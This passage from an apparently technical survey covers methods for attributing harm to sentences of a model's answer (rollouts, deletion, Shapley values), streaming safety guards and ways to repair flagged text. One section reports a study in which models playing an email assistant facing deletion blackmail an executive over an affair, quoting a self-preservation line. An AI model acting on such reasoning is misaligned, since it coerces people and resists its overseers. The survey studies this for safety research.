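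Deleting a sentence measures how much harm it adds to the finished text, while resampling it measures how much it raised the chance of a bad answer, including through its effect on what the model wrote afterwards.

The prefix method also uses rollouts, but it doesn't force the model to write something different. It follows the chance of a bad outcome as the answer grows:

$$V_i = P(\text{bad} \mid s_1 \dots s_i), \qquad B_{\text{prefix}}(i) = V_i - V_{i-1}$$

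*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) defines the value of a prefix as the probability that the finished answer is safe, which is the opposite of V. In reinforcement learning, a step's advantage is the change in expected reward from taking that step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) uses advantage to measure how much each step of a model's reasoning matters.

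Prefix blame and resampling blame are closely related. Suppose the model had a probability q of writing sentence i or a near copy of it, and near copies lead to the same outcomes. Then Vᵢ₋₁ already includes those cases, and

$$B_{\text{prefix}}(i) = (1-q) \cdot B_{\text{resampling}}(i)$$

A sentence that the model was almost certain to write gets almost no prefix blame, however harmful it is, because the harm was already likely before the model wrote it.

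### A worked example

Suppose sentence 7 of the debugging answer reads "This is a beginner's mistake", which is blunt but acceptable. The model completes the answer 100 times from the end of each sentence, and a judge counts how many of the completed answers contain an insult. The table gives invented results for some of these starting points.

| Prefix ends with | Completed answers with an insult, out of 100 | Change caused by this sentence | 95% margin of error |
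|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 5 | 3 | – | – |
| Sentence 6 | 4 | +1 | ±5 |
| Sentence 7 | 40 | +36 | ±10 |
| Sentence 8 | 100 | +60 | ±10 |
| Sentence 14 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence 15 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With N rollouts per prefix, the margin is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_i(1-V_i)}{N} + \frac{V_{i-1}(1-V_{i-1})}{N}}$$

The standard error for sentence 7 is √(0.0024 + 0.00038), or about 5.3 percentage points. The change at sentence 6 is well within its margin of error, so it could easily be due to chance.

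Sentence 7 gets a substantial share of the blame although it insults nobody. Sentence 15 gets none, because any answer with sentence 8 in it already contains an insult. If sentence 15 were a separate insult, the system would have to rewrite sentence 8 and test the rest again to find it.

Resampling gives sentence 8 a higher score. Suppose that 25 of the 100 completions from the end of sentence 7 begin with a near copy of sentence 8, and that 15 of the other 75 contain an insult. Without the near copies, the insult rate is 15/75, or 20%, so the resampling blame is 80 points. Multiplying by 1 − q, which is 0.75, gives the 60 points in the table.

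In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimated prefix values for real harm by sampling 16 continuations of each opening and taking the share that a judge model considered unsafe. With 16 samples, an estimate near 50% has a margin of about 25 points either way, which is too wide to assign blame to one sentence. They used the estimates to train a classifier, where such errors can average out over many examples.

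### Real jumps and sampling noise

Rollouts can locate blame in parts much smaller than a sentence. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) resampled answers at individual tokens and found that even a punctuation mark can determine the final answer.

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 64 rollouts from every token in 1,610 mathematics solutions by seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. They looked for sudden drops in the chance of reaching the right answer, and counted a token as a "cliff" if the drop was greater than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors.

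To test whether cliffs cause failures, researchers took wrong solutions and drew new completions from just before and just after the first cliff token. On school problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 60% of the time from before the token and 23% of the time from after it. Because the completions were new, chance in the original measurements can't explain this gap. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 38% and 36%, based on only four solutions.

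But many of the other cliffs may be noise. If a solution's chance of success stays near 50% throughout, random error alone will produce a false cliff at about one token in 300. For Qwen3-8B, 48% of the cliff tokens were ones to which the model had given a probability above 99%. By the formula linking prefix and resampling blame, such a token can't change the prefix value by more than one percentage point, yet a cliff requires a measured drop of at least 18 points. Ko and colleagues treat these cliffs as a separate type of failure that becomes more common in larger models. It seems more likely that larger models have fewer real cliffs, so false ones make up more of the total.

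*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. With up to 1,000 rollouts per token, most of the fluctuation disappeared, leaving smooth stretches separated by a few sharp jumps. The noise fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many.

Few steps change the outcome much, so a system can pool the rollouts from neighbouring positions. Du and colleagues found that testing each step separately gave many false positives across the hundreds of steps in a solution. They therefore fitted a line with flat stretches and jumps to the whole series, and counted a step only if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the outcome by more than 10 points.

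### The cost, and cheaper tests

Testing n segments with N rollouts each takes n × N completions. The debugging answer has 20 segments, so 100 rollouts for each takes 2,000 completions. These average 10.5 sentences each, or 21,000 sentences in total. In the earlier example, retrying the whole answer until it passed took 165 sentences on average. Measuring blame this way generates more than 100 times as many sentences as the retries it is meant to save. It makes sense for research or for producing training data, but not for repairing a single answer while the user waits.

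The computation required also grows with the square of the answer's length, since a longer answer has more positions to test and more text to complete from each. Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 hours on high-end graphics processors, or about two and a half hours per solution.

Searching by halving can save rollouts. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a small Microsoft model, describes a method of this kind called pivotal token search. The search compares the chance of success at the two ends of a passage. If they differ by more than a set amount, it splits the passage in half and repeats the comparison on each part until only single tokens remain. Otherwise, it skips the passage. Microsoft used the results to build training pairs that differ in a single token.

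On the debugging answer, the search would first find no change in risk across sentences 11 to 20 and skip all ten. It would then narrow the first half down to sentences 7 and 8, using rollouts from six positions instead of 20. But if one sentence raises the risk and a later one lowers it by the same amount, the risk is the same before and after the pair, and the search can miss both. According to the Phi-4 report, the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves almost entirely in one direction.

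When Bigelow, Zur and colleagues sampled every fourth token, smoothing made five rollouts per position as accurate as 25 unsmoothed ones, but it didn't help at 100 rollouts. Sampling positions further apart saved more computation but blurred the jumps, and sampling at intervals of 32 tokens or more effectively missed them.

Deletion can be cheaper still, as a method for a related problem suggests. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, wanted to know which sentences of a source document led a model to write a given statement. Their method has three steps:

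1. Delete a random half or so of the document's sentences, and compute the probability that the model would still write the same statement. Repeat this for a few dozen random selections.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which sentences were present.
3. Use the weight of each sentence as its score.

Let vᵢ be 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is not, and let f(v) be the probability of the statement. The fitted model is

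$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_n v_n$$

The fit penalises large weights in a way that sets most of them to zero, so it can work with fewer trials than there are sentences, as long as only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a document of 98 sentences. The model also doesn't have to generate new text, because the software only computes the probability of an existing statement.

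ContextCite attributes a statement to the model's input, not to the rest of its output. It could help find out whether a failed draft left in the context led the model to insult the user again, but it wouldn't identify which sentence of the new answer to cut. Input and output are easy to confuse because each token a model writes becomes input for the next. In *The Attribution Contract*, Nguyen (2026) describes a summary that contains an invented name. A developer scores everything in the model's context, finds that most of the weight falls on the preceding words of the summary, and wrongly concludes that the source document had no effect. Nguyen argues that a score is meaningful only if whoever reports it specifies what it explains, which segments could be blamed, and what stayed fixed.

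The same fitting method should work on an answer, though none of this work tested it. A program would delete random sets of sentences, a classifier would score the harm of what remains, and each sentence's fitted weight would measure its blame.

### Deleted ideas that come back

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to mathematical reasoning in *Thought Anchors*. They chose ten hard problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they compared the final answers from 100 rollouts that kept the sentence with those from 100 rollouts that resampled it. They discarded resampled sentences that were too similar to the original, because these reveal little about what happens without the original.

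Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered most, while calculations and recalled facts mattered less. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal first. After that, it usually reached the right answer, 19. An older test, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the calculation.

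The wording of a step is a poor guide to its importance. Du and colleagues describe a solution in which the model twice said, in very similar words, that it suspected an error. The first suspicion changed nothing, while the second raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Models that read the solutions were much worse at identifying the important steps than was possible with the rollout data. After training on such data, though, a critic came close to the best achievable score on wrong solutions, the ones that matter for blame. The rollouts could then be run just once, to produce the critic's training data.

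In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), the bad outcome was blackmail. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional firm. Kyle, an executive, is about to wipe Alex, and the inbox reveals that Kyle is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 chains of reasoning that led to blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence.

Removing a sentence often didn't remove its idea, so at first every kind of sentence seemed to matter about equally. A model that no longer writes "threaten to expose the affair" at sentence 12 may write something equivalent at sentence 20, and the outcome stays the same. Macar and colleagues measured how persistent each idea was. They resampled the sentence, looked for the most similar sentence in the new text, and resampled from there if the match was close enough. They counted the rounds until the idea no longer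 appeared.

They then recalculated importance using only rollouts in which nothing similar to the removed sentence appeared later. On this measure, planning sentences stood out as important. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect and usually disappeared after one to four rounds. A critic might well have blamed one of these statements.

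The stricter measure probably exaggerates the importance of plans. A rollout with no blackmail plan anywhere in it almost by definition doesn't end in blackmail, whatever the original sentence contributed. The result for self-preservation is more convincing because its score was close to zero, even though the same selection should have inflated it too. The similarity test is also crude, because it compares sentence meanings numerically and uses the median as the cut-off.

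In the debugging answer, checking only the new sentence 8 is therefore not enough. If the idea that the user is stupid comes from something earlier, the model may express it again in sentence 11. The replacement should also come from the model itself. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten doubts or ethical objections into the reasoning, the blackmail rate hardly changed. Similar sentences that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

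### When two sentences share the blame

Even perfectly measured scores can mislead when sentences interact. Suppose one sentence gives the street where a protected witness lives and another gives the house number. Neither is dangerous alone, but together they reveal the address. Now suppose an answer contains two insults, either of which alone would make it unacceptable. Let harm be 1 for an unacceptable answer and 0 otherwise.

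Deletion gives each half of the address a blame of 1, because removing either one makes the answer safe. It gives each insult a blame of 0, because removing one leaves the other. A system that cuts every sentence with high blame would therefore remove both halves of the address, when removing one is enough, and would leave both insults in place.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, is the standard way to divide a joint result. It adds the segments one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the total. If v(S) is the harm of a text that contains only the set of segments S, then the blame for segment i out of n is

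$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Two sentences can be added in only two orders. In the address example, all the harm comes from adding the second half, whichever half that is, so each half gets (0 + 1)/2 = ½. Each insult also gets ½, because whichever one is added first adds all the harm.

| Measure | Two halves of an address | Two separate insults |
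|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Harm added in written order | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Sentences to cut | Either one | Both |

Unlike deletion scores, the Shapley values add up to the total harm. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), which uses them to divide blame among the words around a target word, notes that they are the only additive measure of this kind. But the Shapley values are the same for both answers, although one answer needs a single cut and the other needs two. A linear model fitted to all four combinations of the two sentences, without the log-odds scaling, also gives ½ each time.

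Blame scores alone are therefore not enough to decide which sentences to remove. The system has to cut one sentence, judge the answer again and continue only if it is still harmful. This correctly removes one half of the address or both insults when the system starts from the Shapley values, but with deletion scores it can't choose which insult to cut first.

Computing exact Shapley values for a 20-sentence answer requires judging over a million subsets of its sentences. *TokenShapley* (2025), which applies Shapley values to the tokens of a source document, also defines its scores over all possible subsets. Testing every pair of sentences takes 190 judgements and would find both cases above, but not a harm that needs three sentences. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method doesn't fully handle results with several sufficient causes.

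### Where harm starts and where it shows

The sentence that causes a harm is often not the one that displays it. In the worked example, sentence 7 made an insult much more likely, and sentence 8 contained it. Ko and colleagues show a solution by Qwen3-4B in which one token cut the chance of success from 69% to 34% and a later token cut it from 44% to 16%. The visible arithmetic error occurred elsewhere. The model then wrote "But wait", corrected itself and got the right answer.

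A part of an answer can cause a failure without being a mistake. In an example from the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, the pivotal token begins one of two equally valid ways to solve an equation, and the model is more reliable with the other. Sentence 7 is similar, so cutting it just because of its high score would be false blame.

A sentence can also predict an outcome without doing much to cause it. Macar and colleagues studied a model that decided whether to interview job candidates. After the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the model rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

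Methods that monitor an answer as the model writes it have to either detect text that is already unsafe or predict whether the answer will become unsafe. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses the example "To build a bomb, first you must". A detector trained to find the first openly unsafe text may accept this opening because it contains no instructions yet. A method that forecasts how the answer will continue rates it as high risk.

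Before a retry, the system must always remove the sentence that displays the harm, because the user would read it. The sentence that causes the harm helps determine where to restart. If the model resamples from the end of sentence 7, 40% of its attempts contain an insult, so it needs about 1.7 attempts on average to produce one without an insult. If it resamples from the end of sentence 6, only 4% do, but it also has to replace sentence 7, which is harmless in itself. It seems sensible to start with the smaller cut and move back only if the new attempts keep failing.

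### Harm with no single source

Sometimes no single sentence causes a large jump. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and picked out reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the first part of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and measured how often the model still chose the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences. The hint had influenced many small decisions, including whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often.

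Gradual failure may be common in models that reason at length. When Du and colleagues examined wrong answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 59% built up gradually and 24% came from a sudden jump. When the model's long reasoning was switched off, sudden jumps were more common than gradual buildup.

Rollouts work poorly when many sentences each add a little to the chance of a harmful answer. Suppose each of 20 sentences raises that chance by 3 points. Near the middle of the answer, measuring a sentence's effect to within 3 points takes about 2,100 rollouts per sentence. Comparing the beginning with the end would reveal the total rise of 60 points with far fewer rollouts, but it wouldn't single out a sentence to cut.

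This differs from a small risk that recurs. *TRACE* (2026) notes that a low chance of an unsafe reply adds up over a long conversation. If each of 50 replies has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, there is a 39% chance that at least one is. But the harm is still in one particular reply, which a system can find and replace.

When several lines of an answer each give a dangerous figure, as in o3's answer about pyrotechnics, deleting any one of them barely changes the judge's verdict. The example with the two insults has the same problem. A better test is to judge short blocks of the answer separately. If only one or two blocks are harmful, the system can cut them. If most are, or if the harm appears only when the judge reads the blocks together, the model should write a different answer.

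## Detectors that mark where harm begins

Measuring blame with rollouts takes too long to do while a user waits. A classifier trained in advance is much faster because it can score every token or sentence as the model writes it. Developers build these classifiers, called streaming guards, mainly to stop a harmful answer before the user sees it. To repair an answer, a system must also locate each faulty segment, which a guard that is good at stopping answers may not do.

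### From scores to a decision

At every token, a streaming guard takes in the user's request and the answer so far, and outputs the probability that the answer is unsafe. It scores only the answer but needs the request as context, because "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmless if the user asked about bread but not if they asked about explosives.

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) built a guard of this kind from a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. They replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs the probability of harm. When the guard monitors 64 answers at once, it takes 0.37 milliseconds per token.

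A rule then has to turn the scores into a decision. Stopping at the first high score would make every isolated spike a false alarm. The Streaming Content Monitor, which Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Judgment to Interference*, waits until k tokens have looked harmful. If cⱼ is the score of token j and θ is a threshold, it stops the answer at the first token t for which

$$\#\{\, j \le t : c_j \ge \theta \,\} \ge k$$

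As Li and colleagues raised k, the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers the monitor caught fell from about 99% to 91%.

HaloGuard 2.0 combines two conditions. It stops at token t if

$$p_t \ge 0.975 \quad \text{or} \quad \min(p_{t-1},\, p_t) \ge 0.70$$

Lenin and colleagues' rule flags harm after one very high score or two fairly high scores in a row. They wanted it to catch harmful answers of only one to three tokens, which rules that need a long run of high scores always miss. This problem barely shows up in benchmarks because they contain few such short answers.

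Suppose a guard trained to detect insults reads the debugging answer, in which sentence 3 tells the user to kill the old process. The table applies both rules to invented scores for a few tokens, with θ = 0.70 and k = 3 for the Streaming Content Monitor.

| Token | Score | Harmful tokens so far | Streaming Content Monitor | HaloGuard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kill" (sentence 3) | 0.80 | 1 | Continue | Continue |
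| "the" | 0.20 | 1 | Continue | Continue |
| "Only" (sentence 8) | 0.15 | 1 | Continue | Continue |
| "an" | 0.40 | 1 | Continue | Continue |
| "idiot" | 0.98 | 2 | Continue | Stop |
| "starts" | 0.85 | 3 | Stop | – |

With k = 1, the monitor would have stopped at "kill". If "idiot" had scored only 0.90, HaloGuard's rule would have stopped one token later, because "idiot" and "starts" would both have scored above 0.70.

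The monitor's count never goes back down, so the false alarm at "kill" still counts five sentences later, and false alarms can add up over a long answer. If each harmless token had an independent 0.5% chance of scoring above 0.70, a harmless answer of 400 tokens would reach a count of three about 32% of the time, but would have two such tokens in a row only about 1% of the time. Real scores of neighbouring tokens are probably correlated, which would narrow the gap.

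Both rules return one stopping point for the whole answer. Once HaloGuard's rule fires, the verdict stays "unsafe" whatever follows, so sentence 15 never gets its own verdict. The real HaloGuard 2.0 wouldn't flag sentence 8 either, because its policy counts a rude answer as safe if it doesn't help with anything dangerous.

### Labels for parts of an answer

A guard that scores tokens is easiest to train on examples with a label for every token, but most safety datasets label only the whole answer. People can mark the harmful parts by hand, as they did with online comments for the SemEval-2021 task on toxic spans, but Li and colleagues point out that this is hard to scale.

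Li and colleagues therefore automated the labelling. They first tried comparing how probable each word was under a censored and an uncensored version of the same model, and asking a strong language model to pick out harmful words. Neither method gave reasonable labels. They settled on having a language model label whole sentences and a program mark the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence as harmful. This would mark "idiot", "starts" and "counter" in sentence 8, so the word labels locate harm no more precisely than the sentence labels do.

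Their dataset contains 12,677 harmful answers to harmful requests, with an average of 21 sentences each. A language model labelled 46% of those sentences harmful, or about ten per answer, compared with two in the debugging answer.

Kelp, a guard from Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba, is trained only on labels for whole answers and assumes that an answer starts out benign and may then turn harmful. Training pushes the harm scores of the first ten tokens towards "safe" and those of the last ten towards the label of the whole answer. For the tokens in between, it penalises scores that change often or fall. The assumption makes sense for a guard that stops answers, because later text can't make an earlier insult acceptable.

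The assumption causes two problems for locating harm. It pushes up the scores of the 12 sentences after sentence 8, although 11 of them are fine. It also gives no information about where the scores should rise, because a single jump from 0 to 1 gets the same penalty wherever it occurs. Kelp therefore has to infer the position from patterns across many answers.

HaloGuard's training data marks the onset of harm in each unsafe answer, labelling every token before it safe and every token from it onwards unsafe. Tokens within 16 places of the onset count three to five times as much as others during training. For most of the data, a judge model quoted the first harmful passage, and software found the quotation in the answer. For a later set, a model wrote a safe opening and a harmful continuation separately, so the onset was known exactly.

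Qwen3Guard-Stream, another guard from Alibaba, gets its labels from rollouts. According to Lenin and colleagues, the developers sample continuations from every prefix and pick the earliest one whose continuations are mostly unsafe. A judge model then confirms the choice.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, avoid token labels altogether. They start from a classifier that judges finished answers, on the theory that it must already pick up signs of harm as it reads. To find those signs, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as violence. The method has three steps:

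1. Run the classifier on safe and unsafe answers, and record the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in each answer.
2. Score each feature j by how well it separates the two groups, using the means μ and standard deviations σ of those values, and keep the best 32 or so.
3. For each new token, multiply the value of each chosen feature, vⱼ, by its score and add up the results.

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}, \qquad c_t = \sum_j s_j\, v_j(t)$$

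Fang and colleagues call this method training-free, although they trained a sparse autoencoder for their main experiments. It is more useful to an editor that the score can fall after the harm has passed. In their examples, the features respond strongly to the harmful words and weakly to the rest.

NExT-Guard also detected harmful answers better on average than the best competing streaming guard. Across three sets of answers, it averaged 84.3 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while the other guard averaged 77.0. The whole lead came from one set. On the other two, NExT-Guard scored 3.4 points lower and 0.2 points higher.

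### Alarms that come before the harm

Fang and colleagues tested the timing on 300 answers in which the harm was easy to locate. People marked the tokens with explicitly harmful content, and the first of these counted as the onset. The positions of NExT-Guard's first alarms had roughly the same distribution as the onsets. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor, both trained on token labels, raised far more of their first alarms near the beginning, before any harm had appeared.

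This is good evidence that the two guards fire early, but weaker evidence that NExT-Guard fires in the right place. Two distributions can match even if a guard fires too early in one answer and too late in another. The test also left out answers in which the harm is hard to locate.

Fang and colleagues blame the early alarms on overfitting to keywords, but some may reflect what the guards learned to do. Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels mark the point where harm becomes likely, which can come before the harm itself. Li and colleagues wanted their monitor to anticipate harm. In their example, an answer calls poaching illegal, then continues with "However" and a guide to poaching. They consider it a success that the monitor responds to "However", but an editor that cut only that word would leave the guide in place.

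Lenin and colleagues found another cause. Of the 144,721 unsafe answers in their first training set, only 2.2% had any safe text before the harm. A guard can do well on such data by classifying the request alone. They tested for this with 332 pairs of answers to the same request, one of which turned harmful partway through while the other stayed safe. The guard gave both answers the same verdict in 86% of pairs, flagging both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. In the remaining 13.9%, it flagged only the harmful answer, so it did make some use of the answers. Its first alarm in the harmful answers came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began.

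To correct this, they trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new answers, in which every safe answer had a harmful counterpart and about half of the harmful ones began safely. The released guard averages the parameters of the original and the copy. It did better than the original on standard benchmarks but was worse than the copy at finding where harm begins. In an earlier round, using the copy alone raised the share of these starting points found from 47.6% to 72.6% and lowered the benchmark score from 81.0 to 76.3. A developer who wants to edit answers might prefer the copy.

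An early alarm does little damage if the whole answer is bad. When a model begins to explain how to build a bomb, it doesn't matter whether the guard stops it at the first instruction or 40 tokens earlier. But in the debugging answer, where sentences are about 25 tokens long, an alarm 40 tokens before "idiot" would fall in sentence 6. An editor that rewrote only the flagged sentence would replace a good sentence and keep the insult. If it discarded everything from the alarm onwards, it would remove both insults, but also 13 good sentences. A system can therefore restart from an early alarm, but can't rely on it to identify the sentence at fault.

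### What early stopping saves

SentGuard, from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), checks whole sentences instead of tokens. It holds each sentence in a buffer until it has judged the text so far, while the model writes the next one. For typical answers of 160 tokens, this added 36 milliseconds in total at ordinary writing speeds, compared with 576 if the model had paused for every check.

The table shows how much of each unsafe answer SentGuard read before it raised an alarm, and how many tokens the model then didn't need to generate. The last column is a rough estimate calculated from the other two.

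| Benchmark | Share of the answer read | Tokens saved on average | Tokens read, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.7% | 64 | 23 |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.7% | 90 | 21 |
| StreamSafe | 9.0% | 164 | 16 |
| XSTest | 7.2% | 253 | 20 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.7% | 451 | 22 |

SentGuard usually decided after about 20 tokens, so the savings depend mostly on how long the answer would have been. It would be expected to decide this early if nearly all of these answers were harmful from the start, as in HaloGuard's first training set, or if it were judging the request instead of the answer. The published scores can't rule out the second explanation. Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. But they count sentences from the beginning of the answer, so an alarm in sentence 1 counts as a success even if the harm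 starts in sentence 5.

The savings would also be smaller for an answer worth repairing. If a guard stops the debugging answer at sentence 8, the model avoids writing 12 sentences, but it still has to write 11 of them later because the user needs them.

### Harm that depends on what comes next

Streaming guards judge each token before the model has written the rest of the answer. A guard may stop at "how to overdose" even though the sentence goes on to discuss prevention. In *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an alarm triggers a second version of the guard, which predicts a summary of what the model will write next, reasons about the whole text and gives a second verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

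FreoStream is built on the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model, which wrongly blocked 28.4% of harmless answers on sensitive subjects. FreoStream wrongly blocked 7.2%, and almost all of the improvement came from the second verdict. The 8-billion-parameter version of the guard wrongly blocked 11.4% without any prediction, but it let more attacks through than either FreoStream or the smallest model. The language model keeps writing while FreoStream works out the second verdict, so the user may see some harmful text unless the system also uses a buffer.

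A repair system that waits for the complete answer doesn't have this problem, because it can read the continuation instead of predicting it. If it ran a left-to-right streaming guard over the finished text, the guard would still score each token without the text after it. A critic that reads the whole answer can use the context on both sides.

### A few bad sentences in a long text

Detectors that read the whole text are more likely to make a different error, which is misidentifying which parts are harmful. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) mixed harmful and harmless social-media posts into numbered lists and asked three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to return the numbers of the harmful ones. When they added harmless posts without changing the number of harmful ones, the models found fewer of the harmful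 posts, and a larger share of the posts they flagged were harmless. The models still estimated fairly well how many posts were harmful, but they were worse at identifying which ones.

The detectors did best overall when about a quarter of the sentences were harmful. In the debugging answer, a tenth are. The detectors also found open abuse more reliably than implied abuse, so sentence 15 would be harder to find than sentence 8. They tended to do better when the harm came near the beginning.

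Checking sentences one at a time avoids dilution but produces many false alarms. On a set of comments of which 11% were toxic, Llama-3-8B caught 98% of the toxic ones but flagged 37% of all comments. At those rates, it would wrongly flag about five of the debugging answer's 18 good sentences. Checking sentence 15 alone would also leave out sentence 8, the context that makes sentence 15 an insult.

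These models are old and small, and the lists had no connected meaning, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a current model reading a real answer. The training data of streaming guards still gives some reason for concern. If nearly half the sentences in a typical harmful example are harmful, good results on similar examples are weak evidence that a guard would find two insults among 20 sentences.

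### Masking tokens and refilling them

A masked diffusion model reads the text on both sides of a blank, so it can score a token in its full context and then replace it. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, used one to build LLaDA-Guard. Most guards read a text and predict the label "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard does the reverse. It takes each label in turn, blanks out random parts of the text and measures how well it can predict the missing words. For a text x, the unsafe score is

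$$s(x) = \log P(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log P(x \mid \text{safe})$$

A positive score means that the "unsafe" label explains the text better. Because this method has to account for all the words it judges, Lek and colleagues expected it to depend less on shortcuts. They attached the same safe answer to a harmless request and to a harmful one. Switching from the harmless request to the harmful one made LLaDA-Guard call the answer unsafe in 6% more cases, compared with 42% for Qwen3Guard and 31% for WildGuard, another widely used guard. Two older guards that use a separate prompt for judging answers did even better, at less than 1%.

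To find the harmful words, LLaDA-Guard applies a version of the deletion test to single tokens:

1. Mask one token, recompute the unsafe score and record how far it falls. Repeat this for every token.
2. Mask the tokens that caused the largest falls.
3. Fill the blanks with the label set to "safe".
4. Ask a separate judge model whether the new text is safe. If it isn't, mask more tokens, up to a fixed limit.

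Lek and colleagues tested this on users' prompts, not on models' answers. With the largest of five editing limits, the judge accepted 60.7% of the rewritten prompts on average, compared with 53.0% when they chose tokens by how strongly the model attended to them while forming its verdict. With the smallest limit, the rates were 37.6% and 21.3%, so accurate localization helped most when the system could change little.

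The acceptance rate varied widely between datasets. The judge accepted 99% of the rewrites on XSTest (a set of short test prompts), 55% on ToxicChat and only 17% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. Masking every token in turn would also be slow for a long answer. With the settings Lek and colleagues used for classification, a 500-token answer would take about 3,000 passes through the model. Masking whole sentences would reduce this to about 120 for the debugging answer, but they didn't test that.

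A rewrite counted as a success if the judge labeled it safe, even if its meaning had changed. In one example, a request for the best ways to cause the end of the world became a request for the best ways to understand the concept of the universe. An answer's meaning could change in the same way. If the system masked only "idiot" in sentence 8, it could produce "Only an expert starts this counter at one", which is polite but presents the bug as correct.

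## Removing the blamed part and filling the gap

Suppose a critic has correctly blamed sentence 8 of the debugging answer. A system can delete everything after sentence 7 and continue from there, replace only sentence 8, mask some of its words and refill them, or ban the wording and sample again.

### Four ways to repair the debugging answer

| Operation | What stays | What the model writes again | What can go wrong |
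|---|---|---|---|
| Cut back and continue | Sentences 1–7 | Sentences 8–20 | 11 good sentences disappear, and the new text may contain new faults |
| Replace the sentence | The other 19 sentences | Sentence 8 | Later text may refer to words that are gone |
| Mask and refill | Every unmasked token | The masked tokens | The words left in place may force a bad filling |
| Ban the wording | Everything before the banned words | Everything from those words on | Paraphrases escape, and the ban catches harmless uses |

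Cutting back suits ordinary language models because they only continue a prefix. The model writes a new sentence 8 and then new sentences 9 to 20 to follow it, so the text should fit together, and the old sentence 15 disappears too. But the cut may also discard the working fix. If each new sentence has a 10% chance of being faulty, as in the earlier example, the chance that all 13 are good is 25%, compared with 90% for a single new sentence.

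An ordinary model can also replace one sentence if the prompt contains the whole answer and a program swaps in the new text. The prompt can leave sentence 8 blank and describe what the new sentence has to convey, to avoid quoting the insult.

Masking and refilling suits masked diffusion models. A smaller mask keeps more of the original but gives the model less freedom. If only "idiot" is masked in "Only an idiot starts this counter at one", hardly any replacement makes the sentence both polite and correct.

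### When later text depends on the removed sentence

Sentence 15 reads "The same goes for the second counter, on line 40", so its meaning depends on what the system does with sentence 8.

| New sentence 8 | What sentence 15 now tells the user |
|---|---|
| None (deleted) | Nothing clear, because "the same" has lost its meaning |
| "Only an expert starts this counter at one." | The second counter is also right to start at one, so both bugs remain |
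| "Start this counter at zero." | Start the second counter at zero too, which is correct and polite |

Whether sentence 15 is correct depends on the replacement for sentence 8, even if the text of sentence 15 stays the same, so the system should judge the whole answer again after a local edit. If a few later sentences no longer fit, it can rewrite them together with sentence 8. If many don't, cutting the answer back to an earlier point may be simpler.

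Code has the same problem, since renaming a function means changing every line that calls it. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?*, gave models 210 requests to edit Python programs. Of these requests, 142 needed changes in more than one place. One model edited by search and replace, quoting the old text and writing the new. It succeeded on 48.5% of the requests that needed one change and 11.3% of those that needed several. Its edits touched every required place in only 21.8% of the 142 requests that needed several changes, and for 45 of the 142 it proposed just one edit. Requests that need several changes are probably harder in other ways too, so missed places may not explain the whole gap.

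### Banning a phrase while the model writes

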